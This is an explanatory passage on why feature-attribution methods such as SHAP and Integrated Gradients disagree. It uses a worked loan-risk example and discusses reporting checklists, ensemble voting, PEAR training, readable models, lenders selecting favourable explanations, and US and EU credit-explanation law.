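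Sarpong and Commey suggest a short protocol:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same model output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and value functions.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by rerunning it with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the rankings still differ after everything else matches.

We can try this on a small loan model. Suppose a lender gives each applicant risk points by the formula

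risk = *s* × *d*² + 0.1*s*

where *s* is how far her income falls below that of a typical approved applicant, and *d* is how far her debt exceeds that applicant's, both in units of $20,000. A rejected applicant has *s* = 1 and *d* = 1, so she gets 1.1 points. Half of her extra debt is on credit cards and half is a car loan.

She receives two reports. The SHAP report ranks income first. It treats card debt and the car loan as separate features and uses the typical approved applicant as the baseline. The Integrated Gradients report ranks debt first. It treats debt as one feature and uses the average applicant (*s* = 0.5, *d* = 0.5) as the baseline. The table shows the results when both methods use the same feature grouping and baseline, with SHAP filling in absent features from that single baseline.

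| Baseline | Debt | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | One feature | Income 0.36, debt 0.56 | Income 0.34, debt 0.58 |
| Typical approved applicant | Two features | Income 0.52, cards 0.29, car loan 0.29 | Income 0.43, cards 0.33, car loan 0.33 |
| Typical approved applicant | One feature | Income 0.60, debt 0.50 | Income 0.43, debt 0.67 |

When both methods use the baseline and debt grouping from either original report, they agree on the top feature, so the conflict between the two reports came from those choices. In the last row, however, the methods share every choice and still disagree.

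When attributions group features differently, adding up the scores doesn't always reconcile them. SHAP's two debt scores add up to 0.58, which would put debt ahead of income's 0.52. But when debt is a single feature, SHAP gives it 0.50 and ranks income first. Splitting debt in two changes the orders in which features can be added, which changes income's average contribution. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem here, because its two debt scores add up to its score for total debt.

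Attributions also depend on which output is explained. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with at least 1 point and explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the points. With the approved applicant as the baseline and debt as one feature, SHAP gives income and debt ½ each, because neither alone leads to a rejection. Integrated Gradients gives both zero, because the decision's gradient is zero everywhere except at a single jump.

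Approximation error is easy to check in this example. If we computed Integrated Gradients with only five steps, taking the slope at the end of each, the scores in the last row would add up to 1.42 instead of 1.10. SHAP needs so few runs of the model here that we can compute it exactly.

Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can never meet this condition if it is taken literally, because they move features away from the baseline differently. But the conflict in the last row still shows that the model is more complicated than a sum of linear terms, squares and products of two features, because the two methods agree on any such sum when they use the same single baseline.

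Running the model directly shows that her low income alone gives 0.1 points, her high debt alone gives none, and the two together give 1.1. Nearly all of her risk score comes from the combination, and telling her that would teach her more than either ranking would.

### Writing the choices down

The applicant could not have done any of this without knowing how each report was made. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. They illustrate it with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model:

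| Item | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Gradient-boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features and display | The 14 columns of the dataset |
| Baseline | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Path or sampling design | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Axioms | Shapley's four properties, plus local accuracy, missingness and consistency |
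| Approximation error | No sampling error |
| Sanity check | Attributions change under random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example doesn't quite meet its own standard, because the ninth item requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and infidelity measures only faithfulness.

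Even a complete checklist may record choices that don't suit the reader. This baseline compares the applicant with everyone in the training data, but she may want to know how she differs from the people who got loans. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not as an adopted standard.

### Matching the method to the question

For Sarpong and Commey, choosing a method means finding the mathematical choices that match what the user wants to know. For a loan model, the earlier results suggest these matches:

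| Question | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| How does she differ from a typical approved applicant? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients, with that applicant as the baseline |
| Which small change would lower her risk score fastest? | The plain gradient, or LIME with very small Gaussian noise |
| Does the model use her gender? | Marginal SHAP, then direct queries |
| Which features carry information about default? | Conditional SHAP, on several retrained models |
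| What would get her approved? | Running the model on changes she could make |

For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal TreeSHAP by default. They also suggest discussing conditional TreeSHAP when a correlation is built into the data, as when one column is calculated from others. The debt-to-income ratio is such a column, and marginal SHAP can pair it with a debt and an income that contradict it.

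Elangovan and Ting object to relying on one well-chosen method. They argue that there is no agreed way to match methods to models, and that Grad-CAM, a method for making heat maps, dominates medical imaging because of historical convention rather than evidence that it suits the networks. Their X-ray experiment showed that a network's explanations can look stable under one method and much less stable under another.

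This is a good objection to someone who uses a single method to claim that a model's explanations are stable *in general*. It has less force against a lender who only wants to compare an applicant with a typical approved one. That lender's harder problem is that two methods may fit the question equally well yet disagree. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both make the comparison in the last row of the loan table, and they rank different features first.

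### Averaging and voting

If two methods fit equally well, one option is to average them. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) propose two ways to do this in *AGREE*. The simpler one converts each method's scores to ranks and averages the ranks. The other gives more weight to methods that agree with the rest.

One way to measure agreement between two methods is to count how many top features they share. Another is to compare neighbourhoods of cases. This second measure describes each past case by the ranks that a method gives its features, finds the cases closest to the current one under the first method, and checks whether these are also close under the second. A method's weight is its average agreement with the others.

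Pirie and colleagues presumably meant to multiply each ranking by its own method's weight, but the weights cancel out of their published formula for the weighted average, which leaves the plain average. Their formula for ranks uses signed scores, which would put the strongest reason against an applicant last, so anyone explaining a rejection should rank the scores by absolute value instead.

They tested the approach with five attribution methods and neural networks trained on eight datasets. They used the combined scores to weight the features in a simple nearest-neighbour predictor, and took a drop in its performance as a sign of poor agreement. For single predictions, they report that comparing neighbourhoods estimated disagreement more precisely than counting shared features. But the nearest-neighbour test favours features that help predict the outcome, so an accurate attribution would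 do badly if the original network relied on a useless feature.

A more basic problem is that the result depends on which methods get a vote. For the earlier model *x*₁*x*₂² + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₃⁶, the average ranks are:

| Methods | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients, small-noise LIME | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 | Second |
| The same three, plus the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.67 | Third |
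| The same three, plus Occlusion and on/off LIME | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.60 | First |

Any of the three features can rank first, even though every method in the table computes its scores correctly. Giving more weight to methods that agree makes this worse. In the second row, four of the six methods use slopes at or near the input and produce identical rankings, so they would get high weights.

A vote among attribution methods is good evidence when their errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel. But the methods often share a baseline or a way of removing features, so their agreement may only reflect those shared choices. When they disagree, it is usually because they calculate different quantities rather than because of errors. If one method ranks features by slope and another by contribution, the average of the two ranks doesn't measure anything in particular.

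Averaging repeated runs of *one* method is different. Those runs estimate the same quantity, and averaging reduces the sampling noise.

A more cautious way to combine methods is to show where they agree. Pirie and colleagues describe a method by Roy and colleagues that colours a top feature green if LIME and SHAP give it the same sign and red if they don't. Pirie and colleagues criticise the method for not resolving disagreements, but it does make them visible to the reader. Elangovan and Ting similarly think researchers should study how explanations depend on the method instead of averaging out the differences.

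### Training the model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. Their method, PEAR, adds a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − *λ*) × prediction error − *λ* × [*μ* × rank correlation + (1 − *μ*) × Pearson correlation]

The correlations compare the scores from two attribution methods. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while rank correlation uses only their order. Raising *λ* puts more emphasis on agreement and less on accuracy. (The published formula has a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement, so the minus sign here follows the stated aim.)

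Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients because they could differentiate both, which training requires. They also used a smooth approximation of the ranks, because exact ranks change in jumps.

They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets. On California Housing, with *λ* = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients ordered the same way rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that were not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%.

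The cost in accuracy varied. These results are for *μ* = 0.75, the setting they used in most experiments:

| Data | Ordinary network | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.75 | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.3% |

Agreement at *λ* = 0.5 barely reduced the network's accuracy on Bank Marketing, but on California Housing it removed about half of the network's lead over the linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, since otherwise the linear model could be used instead. Their networks usually met this standard, but one trained on California Housing with Pearson correlation alone fell below it, at 80.3% accuracy.

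Greater linearity can't fully explain why PEAR improves agreement. The network's output did become closer to linear as *λ* rose, but penalising large weights made networks similarly close to linear and hardly improved agreement.

They also checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless rankings. They doubled the number of features by adding columns of random noise, then measured how often at least one noise column appeared in the top five. With PEAR, this rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the Electricity data but rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. The team concluded that PEAR had not corrupted the explanations, because the rate did not rise systematically and random rankings would include a noise column over 98% of the time. The California result is still a warning, because greater agreement there came with noise columns appearing more often in SHAP's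 top five.

Greater agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are more correct. In the loan example, replacing *d*² with *d* would make SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree exactly, and our applicant would still get 1.1 points. But someone with the same income and twice the extra debt would get 2.1 points instead of 4.1. The methods would agree because the lender had changed its policy, and neither would explain the old policy any better. PEAR therefore can't help someone an existing model has already rejected.

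Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements with PEAR. PEAR's main benefit is practical, since the choice of attribution method matters less when the methods agree.

Sarpong and Commey describe how Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used training to control what the explanations highlight, by penalising a model's slopes for features that people had marked as irrelevant. This requires people to judge each feature, but it targets a definite fault in the model, its reliance on the wrong evidence. Two methods can still agree perfectly about a model that has this fault.

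### Using a model that people can read

A lender could also avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to understand without an attribution method. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that any explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could be used in its place. She also disputes that understandable models have to be less accurate, especially on tabular data with meaningful features.

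One kind of readable model is the falling rule list, a series of if-then rules that starts with the people at highest risk. Another is the generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so a lender can print each curve and show an applicant where she falls on it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree on an additive model whenever they use the same baseline.

Attribution methods can disagree about which features matter most even when the model is a readable formula. For example, the two methods rank the features of *s* × *d*² + 0.1*s* differently. But anyone with the formula can see that debt only matters for people with below-typical incomes, and can answer most practical questions without a ranking.

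The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Pirie and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off between interpretability and performance, and Schwarzschild and colleagues mention critics who think the loss may be too great, for example compared with large general-purpose models. In their own results, linear models were 3 to 8 percentage points behind ordinary networks. However, a plain linear model is about the simplest kind of readable model, and they didn't test additive models or rule lists. A lender can measure the difference on its own data by training both kinds of model. Readable models are much harder to build for photographs or free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

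### When the lender chooses the explanation

So far we have assumed that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be informative. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this *cooperative* setting from an *adversarial* one. A developer debugging her own model gains from seeing several explanations, but a bank that has rejected an applicant has little reason to provide one that helps the applicant challenge the decision.

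Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank has too much freedom for its explanation to be useful to her. It chooses the attribution method, settings and reference data, and each choice can be defensible. In one demonstration, they explained the same prediction about a person's income with four methods. SHAP gave the first feature a high score, while a method based on changes that would reverse the prediction ranked the ninth feature highest. In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everybody instead of with their own group moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to the other.

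In the loan table, three of the six attributions rank income first and three rank debt first. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its policy on debt can report one that ranks income first without saying anything false about the calculation.

The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data, and the two agreed on 94% of their predictions. For a case on which they agreed, SHAP still gave clearly different explanations for the two models. A dishonest provider can go beyond these legitimate choices and manipulate explanations.

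An independent examiner could check whether a lender's explanation fits its model, but she would need permission to run the model on inputs of her choice. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then test the lender's decisions for discrimination directly, without the explanation. Even with the source code and training data, she could show that the lender had implemented SHAP correctly, but not that SHAP was the right method to use.

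This argument is strong for examiners but less conclusive for applicants, who usually can't run the model themselves. If a notice lists three missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, she learns something valuable, whichever method produced the list. But she depends on the lender to include the missed payments in the notice, and Bordt and colleagues are right that the lender may have no incentive to do so.

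One remedy is to limit the lender's freedom to choose how it computes attributions. Elangovan and Ting want companies that submit medical AI to regulators to name their attribution method, because otherwise they can report only the method that makes their explanations look stable. Naming the method reveals the choice but doesn't stop a company from choosing the one that suits it. Requiring lenders to commit in advance to one method, baseline and feature grouping for all applicants would help more. They could still choose among models, though, and might commit to a combination that suited them on average.

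Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion must require readable or otherwise constrained models instead of complex ones. They expect readable models to be harder to exploit, but knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. NASCUS's *Circular 2023-03*, a summary for credit union supervisors, explains that lenders can't simply tick boxes on the bureau's sample form if those aren't the real reasons.

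The accuracy requirement seems to rule out some attributions. Conditional SHAP can give a high attribution to a feature the model ignores, and a lender that listed this feature would be citing a factor it had not scored.

However, Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method. Its official commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These averages resemble the two baselines in the loan example, which led SHAP to rank different features first when debt was a single feature. Both methods also rely on each factor having its own points, which isn't the case when a model's features interact. A notice can list several reasons, so a lender could avoid the conflict in our example by naming both income and debt. With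 dozens of features, it would still have to decide which ones to leave out.

The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* dealt with lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for their decisions accurately. The bureau withdrew it on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal left the duty to give reasons in place, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

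In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe any explanation method, including attribution. Bordt and colleagues had asked legislators to be more specific while the Act was a draft, but the final wording leaves open whether a ranking of features would be enough.

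Most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether a rejected applicant can already rely on it.
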